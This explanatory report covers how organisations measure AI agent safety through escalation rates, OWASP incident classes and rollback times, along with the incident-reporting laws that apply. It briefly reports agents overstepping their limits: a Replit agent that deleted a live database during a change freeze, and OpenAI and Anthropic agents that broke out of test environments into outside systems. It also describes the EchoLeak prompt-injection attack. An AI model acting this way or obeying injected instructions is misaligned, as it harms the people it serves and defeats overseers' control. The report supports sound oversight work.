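# Safety Metrics for AI Agent Deployments: Escalation Rates, OWASP Incident Classes and Time to Rollback

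## Agents, incidents and what is measured

Organisations use safety metrics to judge whether the AI agents in their systems are safe enough to keep running. There are three main kinds. Escalation rates measure how often an agent's work stops and a decision passes to a person. Incident classes sort failures by type, using the categories of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software security risks. Response times measure how long an organisation takes to notice harm, stop it and return to a version of the agent that worked. These metrics are easy to calculate, but defining an action, a stop or an incident beforehand takes care, because a different definition can change the result several-fold.

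### Agents and actions

The field has no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, studied how people use agents in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages. Each use of a tool, known as a tool call, is one action. This definition is practical for measurement because tool calls are logged and can be counted. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, experts at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, generally reserve the term "agentic AI" for several agents that divide up a task and coordinate over longer periods. The distinction makes little difference to counting, provided that every agent's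 tool calls are recorded in the same log.

An agent repeatedly plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an employee asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the claim, until the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent may then stop and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before it tries again. Anthropic divides such a system into the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. A fault can occur in any of these, so restoring "the previous version" may mean restoring earlier instructions or permissions without changing the model.

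Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its public API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is at best a rough guide, because the calls came from one provider and the model judged each one in isolation. A deployer (the organisation that uses an agent, as distinct from the model's developer) also needs a somewhat wider category, consequential actions, which are costly or impossible to undo, or affect people or systems outside the task.

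A chatbot's wrong answer usually does damage only when a person acts on it. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) revisits the case of an Air Canada customer who bought tickets after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay him C$812.02. The customer could, at least in principle, have checked the answer before he paid. An agent with a payment tool can do damage without anyone acting on what it says. Agents carry out goal-directed actions over time "rather than simply providing advice or outputs" (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), and they can repeat a mistake until someone notices it.

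Noe Ramos of the software firm Agiloft warned in a Digital Today article that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale. The article gives the example of a drinks maker whose AI system did not recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, which left the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus units. Suja Viswesan of IBM described another case, in which a customer-service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own.

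### A refund agent's bad morning

A fictional case similar to Viswesan's illustrates each measure. An online shop runs an agent that can read a customer's request, look up the order, check the refund policy, issue a payment and send an email. Staff must approve any refund above €200. One Tuesday the shop deploys a new version whose instructions let it match a request to an order by surname and postcode when the order number is missing, but some customers share both.

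| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The new version takes over all refund requests. |
| 09:40 | The agent pays a wrong customer for the first time. |
| 10:30 | The €200 rule holds a payment. A clerk sees that this customer never bought the item, refuses the payment and takes it for a one-off. |
| 11:10 | An automatic check finds more refunds than returned parcels and sends an alert. |
| 11:25 | Staff switch off the agent's payment tool. By now 46 wrong payments have gone out, seven of them since the alert. |
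| 12:10 | The previous version serves all requests again. |
| Friday, 11:10 | Staff have paid the right customers and recovered the money that they can recover. |

The escalation rate comes from the action log. By 11:25 the agent had taken on 300 requests and made 1,500 tool calls, of which 500 were consequential actions (payments or emails to customers). Work had stopped for a person's decision 15 times. Twelve of these stops were payments held under the €200 rule, two were questions the agent put to staff, and the last was staff stopping the agent themselves. The escalation rate is therefore 5% of tasks, 1% of actions or 3% of consequential actions, depending on the denominator.

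None of those percentages measures whether review stopped the right payments, so a shop could report a respectable escalation rate on such a day and still have had almost no protection. The agent tried to pay a wrong customer 47 times and the clerk caught one attempt, so review recall, the share of dangerous actions that review stops, was about 2%. Review precision, the share of stopped actions that were dangerous, was one in twelve.

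Staff have to determine the incident class from the cause. Nobody attacked the agent; it had permission to use the payment tool and used it wrongly, which is tool misuse under OWASP's list for agents. If an attacker had redirected the agent, the incident would fall under another heading.

The times come from the incident timeline. Detection took 90 minutes, from the first wrong payment to the alert. The clerk's refusal at 10:30 does not count as detection, because the clerk did not know that other payments had already gone wrong. Measured from the alert, containment took 15 minutes and rollback took 60. Staff ended the harm by removing one tool, 45 minutes before they finished the rollback. A report that gave only the rollback time would omit this. Recovery took three days.

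### Incidents, near misses and demonstrated vulnerabilities

The OECD's definitions turn on whether harm actually occurred. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, describe an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these harms:

- injury or other damage to people's health, which includes mental health;
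- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property, so the refund agent's wrong payments qualify as an incident even though nobody was hurt. The shop can record all 46 payments as one incident because the definition of an incident allows for a series of events.

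The payment that the clerk refused is a near miss, an event in live use that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. Suppose instead that a security researcher, working on a copy of the system with invented customers, had found a message that made the agent pay out. That would be a demonstrated vulnerability, a failure that researchers have shown to be possible without harming anyone. It also fits the OECD's idea of a hazard, but a deployer does well to keep it separate from near misses, because it is evidence of what an attacker or an unlucky input could cause rather than of what happens in the deployer's own operations.

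Two well-known cases from 2025 show how easily the categories blur, because press and specialists have called both "incidents". A coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, pass data to outsiders without the user clicking on anything malicious, an attack called EchoLeak. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) record realised harm for Replit but only a demonstrated capability for EchoLeak, because they found no documented harm to a customer. Of the 487 publicly disclosed events in their catalogue, 184 involved harm to a real party, so quoting the full 487 as a tally of harm would overstate it by a factor of more than two and a half.

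### Prompt injection and the two OWASP lists

Prompt injection is text in an AI system's input that makes the system follow instructions its operator did not give. For example, an email to an agent might contain an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. Prompt injection works because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*.

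Prompt injection has ranked first for three years running on OWASP's list of risks for applications that use large language models, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. A branch of the foundation published the 2026 edition, the *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, in August 2026. The list treats the model as a component of a larger piece of software. Its codes include the year of the edition, as in LLM03:2026, because the ranking changes between editions. For the 2026 edition, the compilers checked their experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents, according to Steve Wilson, the list's founder, in the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026).

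The same branch keeps a separate list for agents that plan and act across workflows, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, with codes from ASI01 to ASI10. The older list already had an entry for "excessive agency", but Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project saw a need for more detailed coverage once chatbots had given way to systems that act. Their list includes failures that involve no attacker, and they cite the Replit deletion as an example of a "rogue agent". A code from either list identifies the mechanism of an incident but not the amount of damage, so 46 misdirected refunds and 46,000 would get the same code.

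### Why a count needs a denominator

Suppose the shop has one incident in the spring, when the agent handles 20,000 requests, and two in the summer, when it handles 80,000. The rate falls by half, from 0.5 to 0.25 per 10,000 requests, even though the count doubles. With so few incidents, chance alone could explain either change. The choice of denominator can also mislead. Suppose the agent escalates 15 of 300 requests, and a new version makes ten tool calls per request instead of five. Escalations stay at 5% of tasks but fall from 1% to 0.5% of actions, although the agent refers as many cases to staff as before.

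Public incident catalogues have no denominator, because nobody knows how many agents are running or how many actions they take. Kumar and colleagues stress that their counts therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. The counts also depend on who chooses to publish, and controls that work rarely make the news. They cite a precedent in aviation, where NASA warns users of its voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System that the reports cannot establish total frequency or a stable trend.

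Even with a good denominator, an incident rate depends on how hard people look for incidents. In a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders for the communications company Sinch, 74% had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent over governance failures, ITPro reported in *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*. The share was higher, at 81%, among companies that described their guardrails as fully mature. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, takes this as a sign that careful companies spot failures sooner. He may well be right, though Sinch has a commercial interest in the subject. The difference could also arise because the percentages count companies, not agents or conversations, and companies with mature guardrails may run more agents and so have more chances to roll one back. Either way, a rise in recorded incidents after a deployer improves its monitoring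 is weak evidence that its agents have become more dangerous.

### Who reads the figures

Operators, the staff who run the agent from day to day, decide whether to stop it, which tools to take away and which actions should wait for approval. For these decisions, they need figures by the hour and by type of action. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies abroad, recommends that a person approve any action where an error would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. The agencies also want organisations to put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency, Cybersecurity Dive reported. For the refund shop, that could mean lowering the €200 threshold, which would give the clerks more work.

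A board decides whether the agent should take on more work, how much loss the organisation will tolerate, and what to spend on reviewers and monitoring. It needs rates over a quarter or longer, reported with their denominators, rather than hourly figures. It also needs an account of any incident large enough to change one of these decisions.

Regulators compare many organisations to decide which events to investigate and which kinds of system need new rules, so the definition of an incident matters more to them than it does within a single company. If one shop records a morning of failures as one incident and a competitor records an identical morning as 46, the competitor will look more dangerous only because it records incidents more cautiously. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) propose 29 criteria for incident reports, seven of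 them mandatory, so that reports from different countries can be compared. They expect these reports to help policymakers identify high-risk systems, understand current and future risks and assess the effects on the people concerned.

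## What laws, supervisors and standards ask to be reported

Most of the main laws on AI incidents require a report on each serious event within a fixed number of hours or days, and a few require a monitoring process without prescribing what it should measure. None requires an organisation to report an escalation rate, an OWASP category or a rollback time, so deployers choose most of their safety metrics themselves. The deadlines still affect what deployers have to log, because each runs from a particular moment, such as when staff became aware of the harm or classified the incident as major.

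A company's duties under the EU AI Act depend on whether it is the provider of a model, the provider of an AI system or a deployer. Under the definitions that accompany artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a system's provider develops it, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. If the refund shop rents a finished agent from a software firm, it is only a deployer. If it built the agent on a rented model, it is probably also the system's provider.

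### Duties on model developers

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. They must report "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't set a number of days. A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, sets deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of fundamental rights.

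| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | What the text asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Developer learns that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days; updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Deadline |
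| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Deadline; larger developers also send periodic risk summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incident | Developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Deadline |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count even if no one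 is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The 72-hour limit in the table comes from a description of the act by Governor Kathy Hochul's office. Neither state law requires reports from a business that only uses someone else's model, so a shop would not have to report a faulty refund agent under either one.

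### What regulators have demanded from developers

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested these duties. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both developers told the Commission about the incidents before disclosing them publicly, officials said in CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*.

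The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. By 1 September the Commission had confirmed formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has said in general terms that the requests cover security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation, and the monitoring of how people use the models. Her description covers safeguards and procedures but mentions no standard set of figures that would let the Office compare developers.

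Developers also have to decide what is serious enough to report. In September, outside security researchers disclosed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an event must be before the duty to report applies, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading that duty narrowly.

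Press accounts disagree about whether OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents used a German wiki as a noticeboard. Researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. Infobae links the case to an incident report that the Commission confirmed it had received from OpenAI, while Euractiv states that OpenAI did not report the wiki case. The spokesperson Infobae quotes did not date the report, so he may have meant the one about Hugging Face, which OpenAI did file. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made the Hugging Face break-in reportable but may not cover future incidents. A low number of official reports could therefore be due to a high reporting threshold as easily as to safe models.

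Giving officials more access would not by itself make developers comparable. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office can already demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, but that developers still partly decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers disclose those choices without dictating them. Deployers need to disclose the choices behind their escalation rates in the same way.

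Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its operator can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine. A company that builds on another firm's model can also complain to the Commission if it suspects the model's developer has failed to meet its obligations.

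The US Federal Trade Commission requested documents on safety incidents in 2026. Like the European requests, this one covers whatever records a company keeps. A company can provide incident data over time if it has logged its incidents consistently; otherwise, it will have to reconstruct events from emails and memory.

### Duties on organisations that build or use agents

For other organisations, duties under the AI Act depend mainly on whether a system is high-risk, a category that includes many uses in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. If the same company or group made both the model and the system, the report generally goes to the AI Office instead.

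The Act defines a serious incident, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This threshold is higher than the OECD's, which includes any harm to property.

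| Rule | Who must act | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | What the text asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | None; monitoring is continuous | Not applicable | None | Process |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Provider or, where applicable, deployer becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Deadline |
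| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Deployer identifies it | Immediately | Process, and prompt notice to the provider and authorities |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | Organisations that control personal data | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Awareness | 72 hours | Deadline; approximate counts of people and records |
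| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other EU financial firms | Major incident in information technology | Awareness, then classification as major | 4 hours after classification and at most 24 after awareness; update within 72 hours; final report a month later | Deadline; counts, durations and losses |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule of 2023 | Companies listed in the US | Material cybersecurity incident | Company determines that the incident is material | 4 business days | Deadline |

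The deadlines in Article 73 are maximums. A provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it may send an incomplete report first. Because the reporting period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, a provider may lose days if the deployer is slow to pass on what it knows. Contracts between providers and deployers will need to settle who notifies whom.

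Article 73 also affects rollback. Until a provider has informed the authorities, it may not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule covers investigations and does not plainly forbid an emergency rollback, but a careful operator would save the faulty version, its instructions and its logs before restoring the old one.

#### The dates that changed in 2026

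Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it currently has little to apply to because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including those that determine which systems are high-risk. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. They generally won't cover a system already in service when they start to apply unless its design later changes significantly. Providers often give agents new models, tools and instructions, so whether the rules cover an existing agent could depend heavily on how "significantly" is interpreted.

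The European Commission's guidance has also been delayed. Article 73 required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, with a reporting template, that September. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton, another law firm. The provider would have to report any of these only if it led to one of the serious harms.

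Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidance assumes one faulty system and one occurrence. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which raised prices by reacting to each other, without explicit coordination and without any single algorithm having to malfunction. The objection also has some force for a single agent, which can repeat a small error thousands of times. The Act's definition covers a "malfunctioning" as well as an incident, which leaves room to add up the results of one fault, but the guidance could usefully make that explicit.

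#### Monitoring and the deployer's part

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after launch, under a written plan. The Commission had been due to impose a common template for that plan, but the 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The change is meant to give providers more freedom to fit monitoring to their own organisation, but it will also make the results harder to compare.

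Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* describes a monitoring system set out by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. The system collects and logs indicators, sends automatic alerts and displays the results to the people in charge. The article distinguishes operational indicators from safety indicators and recommends tracking changes in both. An escalation rate would fit easily into such a system.

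Deployers have lighter duties. They must monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents to the provider and the relevant authorities, as Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy* explains. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. These duties are in the postponed part of the Act.

The other laws in the table apply whether or not a system uses AI. DORA, which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025, comes closest to requiring safety metrics. A firm that reports a major incident must give the number of clients affected, how long the incident and any downtime lasted, and what it cost. The SEC's 2023 rule requires listed companies to decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, but sets no fixed deadline for that decision. The European Commission has proposed loosening the GDPR's breach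 rule by extending the reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and raising the risk threshold for reporting. The proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The refund agent's morning under each clock

Staff at the shop learned of the wrong refunds from the alert at 11:10 on Tuesday. Suppose that at 14:00, while going through the payments, they find that some of the agent's emails described another customer's purchases. This is a personal data breach. Under the GDPR, the law most likely to apply, the shop must notify the data protection authority by 14:00 on Friday, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The 11:10 alert was only about money, so the shop's legal moment of awareness came almost three hours after its detection time.

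Article 73 does not apply because refunds are not among the high-risk uses the Act lists, the high-risk rules have not taken effect, and the loss is small. Every payment above €200 needed approval, so the 46 wrong payments came to at most €9,200. If the agent had been a high-risk system and the harm serious, the provider would have had at most 15 days from an alert on Tuesday to report it.

DORA would apply to a bank that ran the same agent, but the bank's staff would probably not classify the incident as major. The criteria include losses above €100,000 and more than two hours' downtime in services that support critical functions, and this agent was without its payment tool for 45 minutes. If the staff did classify it as major at 13:00, the first notification would be due by 17:00. If they sent it then, an update would be due by 17:00 on Friday.

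If the shop were listed in the United States, its managers would have to decide whether the morning's events counted as a cybersecurity incident, since nobody attacked the agent, and then whether the incident was material. A loss of €9,200 would hardly matter to investors. If the managers still judged it material on Friday, the filing would be due four business days later, on Thursday.

The shop may therefore have to report the incident to the data protection authority, or to nobody. An agent can pay out money wrongly for an hour and three quarters without coming near most legal reporting thresholds, so a safety metric that counts only legally reportable incidents can miss such a failure.

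### What official guidance asks operators and boards to see

Guidance from official bodies covers measurement in more detail than the laws do, but it is mostly voluntary. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expects safety metrics to reflect real-time monitoring and response times when an AI system fails. That supports measuring how long it takes to detect and contain a failure, although NIST sets no targets and wrote the framework before agents were common.

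Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action, and regular audits to check whether human oversight works. Such an audit would have to estimate review recall.

Financial supervisors have begun to mention AI agents explicitly. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risk and have firms keep an inventory of the AI they use. That inventory would give a firm a starting point for the denominator it needs to calculate safety rates. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers, suggested in its 2026 oversight report that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions and where to include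 human oversight.

The most specific reporting recommendation for boards comes from guidance on cybersecurity in general. The UK government's Cyber Governance Code of Practice, published in 2025 for directors, recommends formal reporting at least once a quarter, with suitable metrics and an agreed tolerance for each. If directors agree in advance that containment should take no more than 30 minutes, for example, they would need to decide how to respond to a result of 50 minutes rather than just note it. The code doesn't mention escalation rates or agents, so a board would have to extend it to cover them.

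DORA makes part of this compulsory for financial firms. They must tell their management body about at least the major incidents and explain the impact, the response and the extra controls they plan. A board that received only these reports would not learn what happened with the refund agent that morning, for the same reason that the regulator would not.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that model developers must allocate under the Code: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Developers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, with oversight from the company's management bodies. Deployers have no such duty, but the distinction between owning a risk and providing assurance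 about it is useful to them. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on the refund agent's savings should not be the only person who calculates the agent's review recall.

### What an agent incident report should contain

None of these legal texts specifies which facts about an agent an incident report must record. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of such facts for security incidents, in which someone has attacked or compromised an agent. Two of its authors edited contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry, all of whom are co-authors. One of them, John Sotiropoulos, also worked on OWASP's list for agents. Each expert contributed on their own specialism and does not necessarily endorse every part. The paper describes no interviews and no vote on the individual items. The list is best read as informed expert opinion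 that nobody has yet tested on a set of real incidents.

It has 17 fields in three groups:

- The agent and its path to the incident: message histories, reasoning tokens (the text a model produces while working towards an answer), the origin or version of external data, data read and written, theoretical autonomy, and effective autonomy.
- Its capabilities: trust boundaries, available tools, tools actually used, interactions with the operating system, the agent's identity, the chain of delegation, and authentication tokens.
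- Its components: the planned architecture of a system with several agents, the architecture actually in use, the protocols that coordinate the agents, and the messages between them.

Several fields come in pairs, one for the design and one for what happened. At the refund shop, the design let the agent pay up to €200 without approval. The €200 rule worked that morning, so the agent's effective autonomy was the same. A report with both fields would show that the limit was too loose for an agent that matched customers by surname and postcode. If the agent had found a way round the rule, the fields would differ, and staff would look for a fault in the control.

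This much detail is needed because an agent's failure can unfold over many steps. One input and one output may be enough to explain a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent might read a poisoned document, store part of it in memory and act on it weeks later. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could run out before anyone notices a compromise that an attacker has built up slowly. They also point out that the Article 73 reporting duty depends on harm, so it does not cover a compromised agent that has not yet caused serious harm.

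Full records are risky because they can include personal data in message histories and authentication tokens that could give a reader access to the systems concerned. An attacker might even provoke an incident at a rival so that the report reveals the rival's secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence that an organisation keeps from the smaller part that it discloses. For standardised reports, they prefer categories to narrative text, if each category is broad enough to hold a fair number of cases. They leave open which fields should be mandatory and how much activity an organisation should log from before and after an incident.

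The 17 fields would help investigators reconstruct an attack, but they do not include the amount of harm, the time of detection or when staff contained the agent. An organisation that used only these fields in its incident form might be unable to tell its board how long an attack lasted or what it cost.

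## What usage logs show about escalation

No law prescribes an escalation rate, so the published figures come from companies that sell agents and from researchers who collect logs. Most are about coding agents. Work can stop for a person's decision when the agent asks, an automated check holds an action, or the person steps in. The usual unit in coding logs is the turn, which is one instruction from the user plus everything the agent does before it stops.

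- The agent asks. The question rate is the number of turns in which the agent stops to ask, divided by all turns. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, put it at about 3% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.
- A check refers an action to a person. The referral rate is the number of actions referred, divided by all actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example of 3 referrals in 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
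- A person interrupts. The interruption rate is the number of turns that a person cuts short, divided by all turns. Anthropic found a rate of about 5% among new users of Claude Code.

These three rates can't simply be added, because their denominators differ. A deployer who wants one figure has to add up the stops themselves and divide the total by tasks, actions or consequential actions:

escalation rate = (questions + referrals + interruptions) ÷ chosen denominator

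Deployers also need to decide how to count stops. A task with four stops can count as four escalations or as one escalated task. A rate per consequential action can include every stop or only those that held up a consequential action. The refund agent's 15 stops equal 3% of its 500 consequential actions, but only 12 of them held up payments, and counting just those gives 2.4%. Either choice works if the deployer states it and uses it consistently.

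A block by an automated check is an escalation only if a person then has to make a decision. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude usually responds to a block by finding a safer way to proceed or asking the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. A log that records only "blocked" would not show which blocks reached a person.

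### One log, several rates

An example from OpenAI follows 10,000 Codex actions through every stage. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but has no network access. Of the 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed permission to go outside it. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for all 720. With Auto-review, a second agent approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

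Trębacz and colleagues call this snapshot illustrative and warn that the ratios depend on usage and sandbox settings. The snapshot does not include the number of tasks, but figures from another product allow a rough conversion. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, with around ten actions in each. At 40 actions per session, 10,000 actions correspond to about 250 sessions.

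| Event | Count | Share of all actions | Share of actions leaving the sandbox | Average per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to leave the sandbox | 720 | 7.2% | 100% | 2.9 |
| Denial by the second agent | 7 | 0.07% | 0.97% | 0.028 |
| Stop for the user's decision | 3 | 0.03% | 0.42% | 0.012 |

The 720 requests are the closest this log comes to a count of consequential actions, though many such requests are for mundane network calls or simple scripts. Suppose that only 80 of the 10,000 actions were consequential, in line with the 0.8% that Anthropic judged irreversible on its public API, and that all three stops fell on those 80. The escalation rate would then be 3.75% of consequential actions, 125 times the rate per action. The rate per session also depends heavily on the assumed session length. *SWE-chat* logs average about 110 tool calls per session, and at that length the three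 stops would come to 0.033 per session, nearly three times the rate in the table.

Escalation rates depend on what counts as an escalation. OpenAI counts any request to leave the sandbox, which gives a rate of 7.2%. Counting only cases in which a person has to be involved gives a rate of 0.03%. Two companies' escalation rates are therefore comparable only if both use the same definition.

Some companies publish block counts per session. A team at the software company Gusto found that roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a block by Claude Code's auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) presents this as evidence that the auto mode classifier is useful and doesn't hold up legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless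 actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. If that error rate applied independently to each of 40 harmless actions in a session, about 15% of sessions would contain at least one wrongful block. Many actions, such as reading a file, never reach the classifier, and if it saw only ten of the 40, the figure would be about 4%. Gusto's 10% would be a more useful measure of safety if someone had read a sample of the blocks and judged how many were right.

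The escalation rate can depend more on the design of the check than on the agent. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built his own version, which approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack. That implies a referral rate of up to 10%, hundreds of times the rate in OpenAI's example. The difference is not evidence that Nuro's agents were more dangerous.

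### How people supervise a coding agent

For a February 2026 study, Anthropic measured approvals and interruptions across all interactive use of Claude Code by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

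Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That fits both trends, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and some may be replacing a default setting they never liked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have always differed from those who give up after 20. Whatever the reason, a total escalation rate would hide the change. A new user who approves every action produces dozens of referrals and few interruptions, while an expert who watches closely may produce only an occasional interruption.

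In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions outnumbered users' interruptions and increased faster as tasks became more complex. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but concedes that the model may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. A deployer that gives an agent harder work should therefore expect more questions, even if the agent is as safe as before.

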